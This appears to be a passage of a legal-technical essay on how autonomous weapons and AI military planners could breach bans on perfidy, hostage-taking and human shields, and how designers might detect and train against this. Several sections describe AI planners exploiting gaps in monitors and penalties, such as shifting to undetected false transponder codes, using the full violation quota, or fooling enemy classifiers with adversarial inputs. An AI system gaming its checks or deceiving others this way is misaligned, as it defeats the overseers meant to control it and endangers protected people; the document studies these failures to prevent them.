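| Case | Likely legal position | List of signals | Opponent's belief | Opponent that ignores protection |
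|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy tank | Lawful ruse | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| False medical transponder | Perfidy | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Drone that plays dead | Probably a lawful ruse | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Input that makes a classifier see a medical vehicle | Disputed | Allows | Forbids if software can believe | Forbids |

The drone's pretence of being broken is probably lawful, because Article 37 refers to feigning incapacitation "by wounds or sickness", and a broken machine is neither wounded nor sick. Soldiers who walk past it think it is harmless, which is different from thinking that the law protects it. The plan still works in the third test, because even an enemy with no respect for the law might not waste ammunition on a wreck.

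The answer would change if the machine were a humanoid robot that lay on the ground like a wounded soldier. A lawless enemy might shoot it, so the plan would work less well against that enemy and the third test would forbid it. The belief test would forbid it too. The list would still allow it, because lying still is not an emblem. Adding "lying still" to the list would forbid the robot's plan, but would also stop every drone from landing to wait.

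The fourth case relies on a known weakness of image recognition. In 2017 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle, even when they turned it around. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024) distinguishes inputs that make a system assign a protected label, such as "civilian", from inputs that make it miss a target. The second kind resembles camouflage, and the third proxy allows it because even an enemy that ignores the law cannot shoot at what its sensors have missed. A list of signals allows both kinds, because neither has to contain anything a person would recognise as an emblem.

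The third proxy is also easy to calculate in a simulator. The convoy's success rate with false markings falls by 0.50 when the enemy ignores them, while the rate with lawful decoys does not change. Measuring this fall is better than checking whether the plan still succeeds. Suppose a plan that combined decoys with false markings succeeded 90% of the time against a law-abiding enemy and 60% against a lawless one. It would pass a test that required success in half of all runs, even though the false markings accounted for a third of its success.

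But the third proxy forbids too much if a designer uses it alone. A real ambulance also does worse when the enemy ignores the red cross, and a soldier who honestly surrenders does worse when the enemy ignores the surrender. The designer has to exempt true claims to protection, which requires a reliable record of which vehicles are medical (an authenticated digital emblem could supply part of it). The proxy also forbids too little when a false emblem brings no measurable advantage. The plan then does equally well whether or not the enemy respects the emblem, although displaying it still breaches Article 38.

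The belief test handles the ambulance correctly, because the enemy's belief is true. It comes closest to the wording of Article 37, but it needs a model of how the enemy would react on learning the truth about each signal, and few armies will have one. It also misses a false emblem that fools nobody. It is probably most practical to use the list for Article 38 and the third proxy, with its exemption, for Article 37. Similarly, comparing how well a plan works with and without civilians present can help with the ban on human shields.

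### Whether software can have confidence

The dispute over the fourth case began before anyone applied it to weapons that classify their own targets. The Tallinn Manual's experts considered malware that poses as a legitimate update for an enemy commander's pacemaker. The device accepts the update and the commander dies. Most thought this was perfidy, but the others disagreed because "confidence presupposes human involvement".

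Price sides with the minority. On this literal reading, an "adversary" is a person or a group of people, since nobody can kill or injure a computer. Article 37 also refers to leading the adversary "to believe", and computers have no beliefs. The reference to "persons" in the Elements of Crimes supports the same reading. Velenczei, in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (2025), likewise concluded that an autonomous system's capacity to be deceived under Article 37 was "highly limited, if not impossible". Kwik preferred this view in 2024, reasoning that machines only execute their programming.

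Price also gives practical reasons for allowing malware to resemble civilian code. Almost all of cyberspace is civilian, so malware can hardly hide any other way, and states would not obey a rule against it. The law already lets armies use stolen enemy passwords, because each side is responsible for guarding its own. Price thinks armies should be responsible for protecting their computers in the same way.

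Under the literal reading, the sender commits perfidy if the commander has to approve the update on a telephone, because the malware then deceives a person. The sender does not commit perfidy if the pacemaker installs updates automatically, although the commander dies in the same way. Price admits that this is awkward, but answers that the ban exists to preserve trust between people, and that a killing that deceives nobody leaves this trust intact.

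White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026), in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, reject that answer, though two of them previously supported the literal reading. They imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that transmits humanitarian identification codes. An enemy surveillance system classifies the convoy as medical, and a linked weapon system withholds fire. The convoy then releases armed drones, which kill and injure the defenders.

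On their functional reading, a machine relies on a signal if the signal leads it to behave as the law requires towards someone protected. They argue from the purpose of the ban, which is to keep legal signals reliable. Without this reading, they say, there would be a "compliance paradox". The more faithfully an army programmed its weapons to spare ambulances, the easier those weapons would be to exploit, so armies would have a reason to build weapons that ignore the signals.

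Price's account of the pacemaker does not fit this convoy very well. The pacemaker accepted a file that met technical conditions, and its program contained nothing about legal protection. But a targeting system may have a "medical" category so that the weapon will hold its fire as the law requires. If enemies exploit that category, the likely victims include the patients in real ambulances, whom the ban is meant to protect.

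The objection from the wording is stronger. "Believe" is an odd word for what a classifier does, and the behavioural definition of belief cannot answer the objection, because it assumes that acting as if something were true is enough to count as believing it. Price also suggests another remedy for the paradox, in which states would extend the emblem rule to images that look like an emblem to a machine, even if people cannot see them. This rule would not require a finding about belief or intent, but states would first have to adopt it.

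The two readings differ less in practice than in theory. If an operator calls off a strike because a screen falsely shows a medical vehicle, a person has been deceived, and Kwik thought in 2024 that this could more easily count as perfidy. If the false signal is a recognised emblem, Kwik and Wiese consider it irrelevant under Article 38 whether a person or a program detects it. The readings still differ on fully automatic weapons and inputs that contain no recognised sign.

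Even the functional reading does not clearly cover tactics that a system discovers without anyone foreseeing them. White and colleagues leave these tactics aside and limit their definition to deliberate deception by the people who design or operate a system. They expect that a state might claim that a deliberate deception was an accident of the system's learning, and that investigators would need access to the system and its design history to judge the claim.

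Kwik's distinction offers some evidence of intent, since someone who forces an enemy system to assign a protected label is more likely to have meant to abuse the law than someone who only makes it miss a target. This inference is weaker for a learning system, which may have found the protected label by trial and error during training, and that matters for the operators' criminal liability. The comparison with a lawless enemy can still reveal the tactic before anyone uses it, because it does not depend on intent.

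## Stating the bans on hostage-taking and on using civilians as bait or shields

To commit perfidy, a system has to send a false signal, which its designers can record. Taking hostages, or using civilians as bait or shields, may involve no such signal. The machines may only have to stay where they are while people nearby cannot leave, or wait until someone comes to help those people.

### The elements of hostage-taking

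The Elements of Crimes, the companion text to the Rome Statute, define hostage-taking in parts that an engineer can examine one by one. The British regulation *2004 No. 1080* (2004) reprints them. First, the perpetrator must seize, detain or otherwise hold one or more persons. Second, he must threaten to kill, injure or continue to detain them. Third, he must intend to compel someone else, such as a state or a group of people, to act or refrain from acting as an "explicit or implicit condition" for the captives' safety or release. The captives must also have protected status, and the perpetrator must know the facts that establish it.

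Hostage-taking has produced international case law, unlike treacherous killing. Case Matrix Network quotes the 2016 judgment against Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the intent to coerce may arise after the detention begins. Both civilians and captured soldiers can be hostages. In an earlier case, the same tribunal accepted that detention is sometimes lawful, for instance to protect civilians or for security, so the prosecution has to prove that the captor sought a concession.

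Judges have had more trouble deciding who must receive the threat. In Sierra Leone a rebel army, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF), captured hundreds of United Nations peacekeepers in eight attacks. The trial judges found that the captor had to communicate the threat to a third party, not only to the captives, as Case Matrix Network reports. They acquitted three RUF leaders of hostage-taking. The International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Issa Hassan Sesay, Morris Kallon and Augustine Gbao* lists this requirement among the points of law in dispute on appeal. According to Sierra Express Media's *Appeals Chamber Upholds Sentences for Convicted Revolutionary United Front Leaders*, the appeal judges found that some RUF fighters had taken hostages after all, but did not hold the three leaders liable. A monitor could look for threats in outgoing messages, but it will miss some cases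 if the law does not require a threat to reach a third party.

### How a planner could produce the pattern

A single armed drone can hardly take a hostage. It might keep a man inside a building by hovering at the door, but hostage-taking also involves a demand, and a controller that chooses only speed, direction and when to fire cannot make one.

Suppose instead that a planner directs many platforms around a town held by an enemy garrison. It posts vehicles on the two roads out, keeps drones over the footpaths and offers by radio to reopen the roads once the garrison withdraws. The families in the town cannot leave until the soldiers do. This comes close to meeting all three elements of hostage-taking, but the planner's log contains only commands such as "hold position", "deny route" and "send message".

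The planner could even omit the message if the garrison has learned from earlier towns that the roads reopen when it withdraws, since the condition is then implicit.

It is uncertain whether judges would regard a whole town as detained. Case Matrix Network's guide to proving the crime includes detention in a place that is not enclosed, so a prosecutor does not need to show that people were locked in a room. But the peacekeepers in Sierra Leone were captives in the ordinary sense, and the situation of people in a town behind roadblocks is quite different.

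### What a monitor would have to detect

Surrounding a garrison is an ordinary and often lawful way to fight, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every cordon would be useless. It would have to find out whether the planner lets civilians go only in return for something. One measure is

K = P(release | the enemy concedes) − P(release | the enemy refuses),

where P is the share of simulated runs in which the families get out within, say, a day. If a checkpoint lets them through in 90% of runs whatever the garrison does, K is zero. If they get out in 90% of runs when the garrison gives way and 10% when it refuses, K is 0.80.

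K is high even for lawfully held prisoners of war, because an army may hold them until the fighting ends and will send them home when the enemy surrenders. The monitor therefore needs a record of whom the army holds and on what legal ground. It must also check for threats against people close to the captives, because the definition in the ICRC's *Hostages* includes such threats.

Under the Karadžić judgment, a cordon that began as a lawful siege can become hostage-taking on its third day if the planner starts to use the families as leverage. A monitor that approved the cordon on the first day and did not check again would miss the change. So would one that checks only each vehicle's next move, because no vehicle has to do anything new. The monitor has to track who cannot leave, which platforms are stopping them, and what would make the planner let them go.

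A designer could avoid some of this with a wider rule that the planner may never make civilians' passage depend on the enemy's response. Nobody would then have to establish an intent to compel. But the rule would also stop the planner from arranging local truces in which both sides open a road at the same moment, so people would have to negotiate those.

### Where shielding ends and bait begins

The same act can be both hostage-taking and shielding. Bosnian Serb forces held peacekeepers at places that NATO might bomb, including ammunition bunkers and a radar site. According to the ICRC's *Rule 97. Human Shields*, the Yugoslavia tribunal described this as using "human shields" when it reviewed the indictment. In 2016 the tribunal convicted Karadžić of taking the peacekeepers hostage.

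Using civilians as bait is harder to classify. The ICRC concludes that shielding requires deliberately putting civilians and military objectives together with the specific intent of preventing an attack on those objectives. Schmitt, in *Human Shields in International Humanitarian Law*, describes it as the use of protected persons "to deter attacks". A commander who uses injured civilians to draw enemy soldiers into an ambush wants those soldiers to come, so he is not using the civilians as shields in this sense.

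The argument that Article 51(7) of Additional Protocol I covers him anyway depends on the word "favour". But the article first bans using civilians to make places immune from military operations, and "favour" appears in a clause that starts "in particular", so it may only illustrate that ban. The Elements of Crimes are more helpful to a prosecutor. They require that the perpetrator moved civilians or "otherwise took advantage" of their location, and that he intended to shield, favour or impede military operations. They do not mention immunity, though the Rome Statute itself does.

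A designer does not have to settle this dispute, because other rules cover much of the same ground. The table assembles them.

| Rule | What it requires | What it misses on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Article 51(2) | No attacks on civilians, and no violence meant mainly to terrorise them | Bait that nobody attacks |
| Article 51(7) | No shielding with civilians, and no directing their movements in order to shield | Bait, on the narrow reading |
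| Articles 57 and 58 | Constant care to spare civilians, and moving them away from military objectives where feasible | Much depends on judgement |
| Protection of the wounded and of medical staff | No attacks on the wounded or on the medical staff who come for them | Ordinary soldiers who come to help |

The last gap is real because the law protects a medic who runs to a wounded man, but an infantryman who does the same remains a lawful target. A machine could therefore wait beside a casualty and fire only at lawful targets.

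In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill* (2019), Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer, imagines a similar case. "Surrender Bot", a robot with a powerful laser, keeps learning on the battlefield how best to make enemy soldiers give up. Sometimes it injures a man without killing him because his screams persuade those nearby to surrender. The robot still obeys a fixed rule against attacking anyone who is wounded or has surrendered, since the man was unhurt when the laser hit him.

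Schuller uses the story to discuss a different ban, on unnecessary suffering, and warns that designers must assume a machine may take any option they have not excluded. The obvious wording of a rule on bait would miss the robot's plan, because the victim becomes a protected person only halfway through it. The rule therefore also has to cover people the machine would wound as part of its plan.

### A ban written as a list

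In one area states have already replaced a general standard with a list. *Amended Protocol II* (1996) belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose protocols each restrict particular kinds of weapon. It defines a booby-trap as a device meant to kill or injure that works unexpectedly when someone disturbs or approaches "an apparently harmless object" or does something that seems safe. Article 7 forbids booby-traps that are in any way attached to or associated with

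- internationally recognised protective emblems, signs or signals
- sick, wounded or dead persons
- burial or cremation sites and graves
- medical facilities, equipment, supplies or transport
- children's toys, and other portable objects made for the feeding, health, hygiene, clothing or education of children
- food or drink
- kitchen utensils or appliances, except in military places
- objects clearly of a religious nature
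- historic monuments, works of art or places of worship that form part of a people's heritage
- animals or their carcasses.

Most entries name something that a camera might recognise. A soldier breaches the article by putting the device there, whatever he intended and whether or not anyone touches it. Such a rule suits a machine much better than one about betrayed confidence. The kitchen exception also shows how drafters can handle context by naming the places where a pot is more likely to belong to a soldier than to a family.

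The rules on treachery and perfidy apply alongside Article 7, so a trap that is not on the article's list may still be unlawful. Article 7 also forbids harmless-looking portable objects built to contain explosives. It allows traps in towns where ground forces are not fighting only if the traps are close to a military objective or the army protects civilians with measures such as sentries, warnings or fences.

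An armed drone that waits near a wounded man and fires when someone approaches works much like a booby-trap. A lawyer might call it one because the definition covers "any device or material". Another might answer that a drone several hundred metres away is not associated with the man. A programmer has to turn "associated with" into a number, such as a minimum distance between an armed platform and any casualty, but the treaty gives no such number. Article 7's list also covers only devices, so it does not apply if human soldiers do the shooting and the planner just chooses the place.

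### Baiting in Iraq

In 2007, trials of American soldiers revealed a sniper tactic that tests where such rules begin to apply. The snipers left an object in the open and shot whoever tried to take it away. Taipei Times (2007) quotes a sworn statement by Captain Matthew Didier, who led a sniper platoon: "Basically, we would put an item out there and watch it." Didier regarded an attempt to leave with the item as a sign that the person would use it against US forces. The Army declined to confirm that a baiting programme existed and denied having any classified programme that authorised the murder of civilians.

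The trials did not settle whether the tactic was lawful. Crook, in *Army snipers acquitted of murder charges in killings of Iraqis*, reports that courts-martial acquitted two snipers, Michael Hensley and Jorge Sandoval, of murder but convicted both of planting items on the dead. The killings do not seem to have been part of the programme, but defence lawyers argued that the programme might have encouraged them by making the legal limits less clear.

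The bait in Iraq was detonation cord and similar material, so the soldiers did not use anyone's suffering to attract the enemy. The danger was that civilians might pick up the items, and DefenceTalk quotes Eugene Fidell, president of the National Institute of Military Justice, who wanted the programme examined closely for that reason.

Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people pass the item and 50 of them are insurgents. If 60% of the insurgents and 6% of the civilians take it, the snipers will shoot 30 insurgents and 57 civilians. An insurgent is ten times as likely as a civilian to take the item, but about two-thirds of the dead are civilians because far more civilians pass it. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires soldiers to consider a person a civilian in case of doubt. An autonomous weapon that treated picking up an item as a sign of being an enemy would make the same mistake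 as the snipers, but faster.

### Strikes on rescuers

In several recent wars, including those in Syria and Ukraine, investigators have accused forces of bombing a place and then bombing it again after rescuers arrived. A second strike aimed at civilians or medical staff is unlawful under the first and last rules in the table, so no special rule on bait is necessary. But an attacker can argue that the first strike failed to destroy a military target and that the second was another attempt.

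Both explanations fit the same explosions, but they give different reasons for the timing of the second strike. A planner's operators can investigate the reason by running the plan again in a simulation where nobody is hurt and no rescuers come. In that simulation, a second attack on a surviving missile launcher is worth as much as before, but an attack meant for the rescuers would achieve nothing.

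### A common test

The same comparison can serve for shields and bait in general. It asks whether a plan becomes more valuable because protected persons are present or in danger. For a plan π, the difference is

D = E[U(π) | with them] − E[U(π) | without them],

where U is the plan's military score and E its expected value. A positive D is a warning.

A hypothetical planner has to stop an enemy column and gets one point if it succeeds. It can attack at a bridge, launch drones from a truck parked beside a block of flats, or wait near a stranded bus. The invented numbers below give each option's chance of success.

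| Plan | No civilians | Civilians present but safe | Civilians in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at the bridge | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Launch from beside the flats | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wait near the bus | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Civilian traffic makes the bridge plan slightly worse, because the drones must sometimes hold their fire. The flats add 0.30 to the second plan because the enemy will not shell them. This is shielding, and it works even if the residents are in no particular distress. The bus adds nothing if its passengers are well, because the column drives past, but it adds 0.60 if they are hurt, because the column stops to help.

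A tester therefore needs two comparisons, one between having passengers absent and present, and one between having them safe and in danger. With only the first, the tester would find no fault with the bus plan if the simulated passengers were always safe. The second also measures how much a planner would gain by putting the passengers in danger if it could, which here is 0.60.

The test's result depends on what the score counts. With the invented figures for Iraq, a sniper unit scored on insurgents killed gets 30 whether or not civilians pass by, so D is zero and the test does not flag the tactic, although 57 civilians die. A unit scored on everyone killed gets 87 with civilians present and 30 without, so D is 57. Crook notes that the cases drew attention to pressure from senior officers for more "kills". The test can expose a score that rewards civilian deaths, but counting only insurgents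 does not make the tactic safe, so the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters needs its own check.

### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The test follows an old distinction in ethics between harming people as a means to an end and harming them as a foreseen side effect. The doctrine of double effect treats the first as harder to justify. In the standard example, one pilot bombs a city to break the enemy's morale by killing civilians, and another bombs an arms factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die. If no civilians were there, only the second pilot would still have a reason to attack, and it would be just as strong.

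The law makes a similar distinction. Article 51(2) forbids the first attack outright. The second is subject to the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A value of D at or below zero therefore doesn't indicate how many people a plan may kill, and the bombing of the factory passes the test whether it kills three neighbours or three thousand.

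Critics of the doctrine point out that the first pilot does not strictly need anyone to die. The people would only have to look dead until the enemy surrendered, so he might claim that he does not intend their deaths. The difference D avoids this argument because it removes the civilians altogether, so it does not matter which part of their fate the plan required. D also detects shielding, which works best if nobody is harmed.

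But the test misses one way of using harm as a means. Suppose refugees block a road and a planner fires on them to clear it. The plan would have gone better without the refugees, so D is negative. In 1989 the philosopher Warren Quinn distinguished agents who profit from their victims' presence from agents who remove victims as an obstacle. The test detects only the first kind. For the second, the designer must rely on the plain ban on attacking civilians, which the machine can apply without simulation if it can recognise civilians.

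### Lawful plans that depend on civilians

An army that waits for an evacuation before attacking is doing what the law is meant to encourage, but a badly built test would penalise it. Suppose an immediate attack succeeds 80% of the time, and an attack after the evacuation succeeds 70% of the time because the enemy has had time to dig in. If the town were empty, the army could attack immediately and would succeed 80% of the time. D = 0.70 − 0.80 = −0.10, so the plan passes.

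Now suppose the designer subtracts 0.50 for the civilians whom an immediate attack would kill. Attacking at once then scores 0.30, so waiting is better by 0.40, but only because civilians are there. A test based on a plan's advantage over its alternative would flag waiting, even though it is the humane choice. The designer should apply the test to the plan's own military score and leave out points for sparing or rescuing people. Otherwise the test would also flag a mission to evacuate civilians, since the mission is worth nothing without them.

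Other lawful plans do have a positive D, such as a plan that relies on residents telephoning to report where the enemy is. To distinguish such plans from shielding, the tester can repeat both runs with an enemy who does not care what happens to civilians. Parking beside the flats then gives no advantage, since that enemy shells them anyway, and the advantage of the injured passengers also disappears, but the residents' reports are as useful as before.

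A plan should not be cleared just because its advantage survives this second comparison. Soldiers who forced villagers to walk ahead of them through a minefield would gain an advantage even if the enemy cared nothing for the villagers. A positive D should therefore send the plan to a human reviewer, who can use the second comparison to see where the advantage comes from.

The hardest case is again an evacuation. The garrison sends half its men to escort the buses, and the planner waits until then to attack the other half, which raises its chance of success from 0.80 to 0.90. The garrison would have sent no escort if the civilians had not needed help or if it had been indifferent to them, so both comparisons flag the plan. But many lawyers would probably see the attack as an ordinary use of the enemy's weakness if the buses are far away and the planner did nothing to cause or prolong the evacuation.

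A designer could add a condition that the plan must have caused or worsened the danger. For shields this would be too lenient, because the Elements of Crimes also cover someone who takes advantage of where civilians already are. For bait it would excuse a commander who finds injured people on a road and leaves them there because they are useful to him. Someone has to choose what the ban should cover, because more simulation cannot settle that question.

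### Simulating a world without the civilians

Even with D clearly defined, the tester must decide what the world without the civilians would look like. If the garrison is in the town to police its residents, an empty town would have no garrison. Every plan to attack the garrison would then be worthless without civilians, and so would fail the test. The tester therefore has to keep the garrison in place and remove only the residents. But the planner may never have encountered soldiers guarding an empty town in training, so it may behave erratically.

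A block of flats protects the truck only if the enemy thinks people live there, so the tester must change what the simulated enemy believes along with the facts. If the tester empties the flats but the enemy still believes they are full, it will hold its fire as before, and D will be zero for a plan that plainly uses civilians as a shield. For bait, the simulated soldiers must also be willing to stop for injured people. If they never stop, the test will miss every plan that uses bait, although real soldiers might well stop.

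Small differences also take many runs to detect. If a plan succeeds about half the time and the tester runs it n times with civilians and n times without them, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(0.5/n). For the true difference to be twice the standard error, n must be 800 if the difference is 0.05 and 20,000 if it is 0.01. Using the same random events in both sets of runs can reduce these numbers, but a detailed model of how frightened people and enemy soldiers behave may be too slow for even a few hundred runs during a battle. The comparison is more practical when staff prepare a plan in advance. A vehicle that has seconds to act will probably need simpler rules closer to the booby-trap list, such as a minimum distance from anyone who is wounded.

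## Training a system to keep within the bans

A list of emblems or a comparison of simulated runs can help a designer recognise a forbidden plan, but a learning system will still adopt that plan if it scores best. The designer therefore has to change what training rewards. The invented convoy planner can be used to compare such changes. Its trucks get through 40% of the time on the open road, 60% with lawful decoys, and 90% with false red crosses if the enemy honours medical markings. Good training would lead the planner to choose the lawful decoys.

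### Penalties

The simplest change is to run a detector on every simulated trip and subtract L points whenever it finds false markings. If the detector catches a share r of them, false markings score 0.90 − rL on average. They score lower than the decoys only if rL exceeds 0.30. L must therefore exceed 0.6 if the detector catches half of them, and 6 if it catches 5%.

A larger penalty cannot always make up for a poor detector, because detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose this one wrongly flags 2% of trips with lawful decoys and never flags trips on the open road. With a penalty of L, the decoys then score 0.60 − 0.02L on average. If L is 20, they score 0.20, half the score of the open road, so the planner chooses the open road over a lawful ruse. The table gives the average scores when the detector catches 5% of false markings.

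| Penalty L | False markings | Lawful decoys | Open road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20 | −0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

No penalty L makes the decoys the planner's single best option here. The planner chooses the false markings when L is below 10 and the open road when L is above 10, and all three options tie at exactly 10. Let r be the share of false markings the detector catches and f its rate of false alarms. The decoys beat the markings when L > 0.30/(r − f) and beat the open road when L < 0.20/f. Both conditions can hold only if r is more than 2.5 times f. If a better detector catches half of the false markings and raises no more false alarms than before, any penalty between 0.625 and 10 makes the decoys the best option.

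An average detection rate can also mislead the designer. Suppose the detector always recognises a painted red cross and never recognises a false medical transponder code. If the planner at first uses both equally often, r is 0.5. Training then shifts the planner to using only the transponder code, so r falls to zero and no penalty has any effect. Painted crosses are easy to catch in a simulator because its software records the paint, but forms of the deception that nobody thought to list go undetected.

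*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) points out that a learner can respond only to what it observes. If the planner's inputs do not show whether a truck carries ammunition or patients, no penalty can teach the planner to mark only the trucks that carry patients.

Experiments confirm that penalties are hard to set. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle and penalised it for leaving a safe area narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot ran the circle and incurred enormous penalties, while with a weight of 5 it stayed in the safe area but never learned to earn any reward.

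### Limits on how often

Constrained training spares the designer the guesswork. The designer states a limit, and the algorithm works out how heavily to weigh violations. The standard formulation, which Achiam and colleagues take from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman, is to find the policy π that maximises

J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], subject to J_C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ d.

Besides the reward rₜ, each step has a separate cost cₜ for violations, and d is the limit on J_C. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less. The convoy planner makes only one decision per trip, so if cₜ is 1 when a trip uses false markings and 0 otherwise, J_C is the share of trips with false markings.

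Suppose the designer sets the limit d at 0.05, which allows false markings on 5% of trips. A planner that always uses decoys scores 0.60. One that uses false markings on 5% of trips and decoys on the rest scores 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.615, so the best policy uses the whole quota. The robots that Achiam and colleagues trained with their constrained algorithm also ended up almost exactly at their limit.

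The algorithm counts only the violations that the detector catches, so an imperfect detector makes the actual limit higher than the stated one. If the detector catches half of the false markings, a 5% limit allows them on 10% of trips. If it catches 5% of them, the planner can use false markings on every trip and still meet the limit.

A quota makes sense for a cost such as battery use, where a small overrun does little harm. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that a quota misstates the aim when even one violation is unacceptable. They note that most earlier work allows some violations, with a typical limit of 25 in Safety Gymnasium, a common set of test tasks. They instead require the probability of ever incurring a cost to be zero, which is equivalent to an expected cost of zero because costs are never negative. The ban on perfidy has the same form, because the law does not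 permit even an occasional false surrender.

According to Wagner and colleagues, when the limit on violations is zero, some existing algorithms keep breaking it and others hardly do the task at all. One reason is that an algorithm may cut violations in whichever way is quickest. For example, a planner might be able to send trucks past a clinic lawfully but at first often park them beside it for cover. The quickest way to stop the parking is to avoid that road altogether, and the planner may then never learn to send trucks past without stopping. Wagner and colleagues require each training step to achieve only a fixed fraction of the greatest possible reduction in violations, which leaves room to learn the lawful use of the road. For problems with finitely many situations and actions, they prove that an idealised version of their method reaches zero violations and the highest reward compatible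 with that. The practical version only approximates the idealised one.

With a perfect detector, a zero limit on violations would be enough in the convoy case, since the planner would choose decoys and score 0.60. With 2% false alarms, however, the detector would also flag some decoy trips, putting decoys over the limit and leaving only the open road. A detector can also miss violations. If the planner uses false markings on 1% of trips and the detector catches one in twenty of those, there is a 61% chance that it detects none in a batch of 1,000 trips.

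Strict priority is another way to express an absolute ban. The algorithm compares policies first by how well they respect the ban and uses military success only to break ties. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that even an infinitesimal gain in the first objective then outweighs a large gain in the second. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues developed algorithms for this, proved that they converge to policies that respect the ordering, and applied them to safety constraints.

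When every option carries some risk, none meets a zero limit, but strict priority still selects the option with the lowest risk, whatever the effect on the mission. If the planner may keep its trucks in the depot, and the open road has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it will never send a convoy. In practice the designer would have to treat very small differences in risk as ties, which brings back a small quota.

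### Removing the incentive

All these methods leave the planner with something to gain from false markings, then try to outweigh or cap that gain. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose removing the gain from the score. Their method is meant for what they call "delicate" parts of the world, where a good reward is hard to write and manipulation can easily do harm. They give a person's political beliefs as an example, and an enemy's trust in the red cross seems to qualify too.

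The method has five steps.

1. Divide the situation into a delicate part, Z, and everything else.
2. Draw a diagram of what affects what, and find every route by which an action changes Z and Z then changes the score.
3. Choose a default action, written ā, that involves no manipulation.
4. Estimate how Z would develop under the default.
5. Score each possible action a as if Z had developed in that way, while everything else responds to a as usual.

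The planner then trains on the score U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the delicate part as it would be under the default. An action can still change Z, but that change does not affect the score.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives it 1 point. A short path gives 10, but a person stands in the way, and the agent can push him into the river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push him in and take the short path. The new score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so the agent gains nothing by pushing him and takes the long path, even though no one set a penalty for the push.

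For the convoy, let Z be the enemy's belief that the law protects the trucks, and let the default be the open road without markings. The new score is then calculated as if the enemy did not believe the trucks were protected, whatever the planner paints on them, so false markings score 0.40. The decoys still score 0.60, because they work by drawing the enemy's attention elsewhere. The planner therefore chooses the decoys without a detector or a penalty. Ward and colleagues prove that a system can intentionally cause an outcome only if there is a route from its decision through that outcome to its score. The new score cuts the route through the enemy's belief, so the planner can no longer intend, in their sense, to win the enemy's trust.

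To make this work, the designer needs a correct diagram, and Farquhar and colleagues admit that it is often unclear how to divide up a real situation. The designer must also be able to observe at least some of the delicate part, which is hard when that part is a belief. Beyond a single time step, real-world experiments generally cannot measure the new score, because the enemy would have to react to unmarked trucks while looking at marked ones. A simulator can calculate the score if its model of the enemy is good enough.

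The choice of default also matters. If the designer took it from an army that already painted red crosses on its supply trucks, the score would be calculated as if the enemy would hold its fire whatever the trucks looked like. Every option would then get about 0.90, and the planner would learn nothing useful from training.

A correct score removes the gain from misleading the enemy about protection, but it doesn't discourage doing so. Decoys combined with false red crosses score 0.60, the same as decoys alone, so the planner might use both, which would breach the ban on misusing the emblem. A small penalty can break the tie. It can be as low as 0.1 because it no longer has to outweigh a gain, and a 2% false alarm rate then lowers the score for decoys by only 0.002.

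A system can also cause harm as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues simulated a service that recommends articles to users, whose tastes shift towards whatever it shows them. Removing the incentive to change people's tastes slowed the drift with little loss of accuracy, but tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only where unintended influence does little damage. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and think it is hard to prove.

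The method works less well for bait and shields. If the person in the ice-cream example falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, which Farquhar and colleagues consider desirable. Similarly, a planner that finds a bus full of injured passengers on the road may still wait beside it for the enemy to stop and help. The planner has no reason to injure the passengers, but the ambush keeps its full score of 0.80 because they would be injured under the default too. People who already live in a block of flats are also part of the default, so parking a truck beside them keeps its score of 0.70.

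To remove these incentives, the designer would have to score plans as if the enemy did not care about civilians. The ambush then scores 0.20, the truck beside the flats 0.40 and the attack at the bridge 0.45, so the planner chooses the attack at the bridge. The designer would need a separate way to let the planner use the enemy's real concern for civilians lawfully, for example when it arranges an evacuation.

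Hostage-taking often unfolds over days, and *MONA* (2025) describes a training method that changes incentives over time. Each action earns an immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, and nothing for what happens at later steps. An ordinary learner may close the roads out of a town on Monday because the families' plight makes the garrison give way on Wednesday. A learner trained with MONA gets no credit for what happens on Wednesday, so it closes the roads only if the overseer approves of that on Monday. This leaves the overseer with the hard task of noticing that a routine roadblock will become leverage. The method also doesn't address false markings, because their benefit comes within a single decision.

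### Learning the limits from examples

Kwik and Wiese suggest a more direct remedy for the network defender that might pose as the Red Cross. After trial-and-error training, people would train it further by supervised learning, which adjusts a system to reproduce answers that people have marked as correct. This training would cover which internet domains, signs and addresses it must never imitate. The defender could still invent its own defences, but people would have decided in advance which disguises it may use.

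Kwik and Wiese say that combining the two kinds of training is technically difficult, partly because there are so many possible actions and observations. If a disguise has ten features, each with 20 possible values, there are about ten trillion possible disguises. If lawyers labelled 10,000 of them, the defender would have to extend the lawyers' judgements to all the others. A fixed list of forbidden addresses requires no learning or guesswork, but it misses every forbidden disguise that is not on it.

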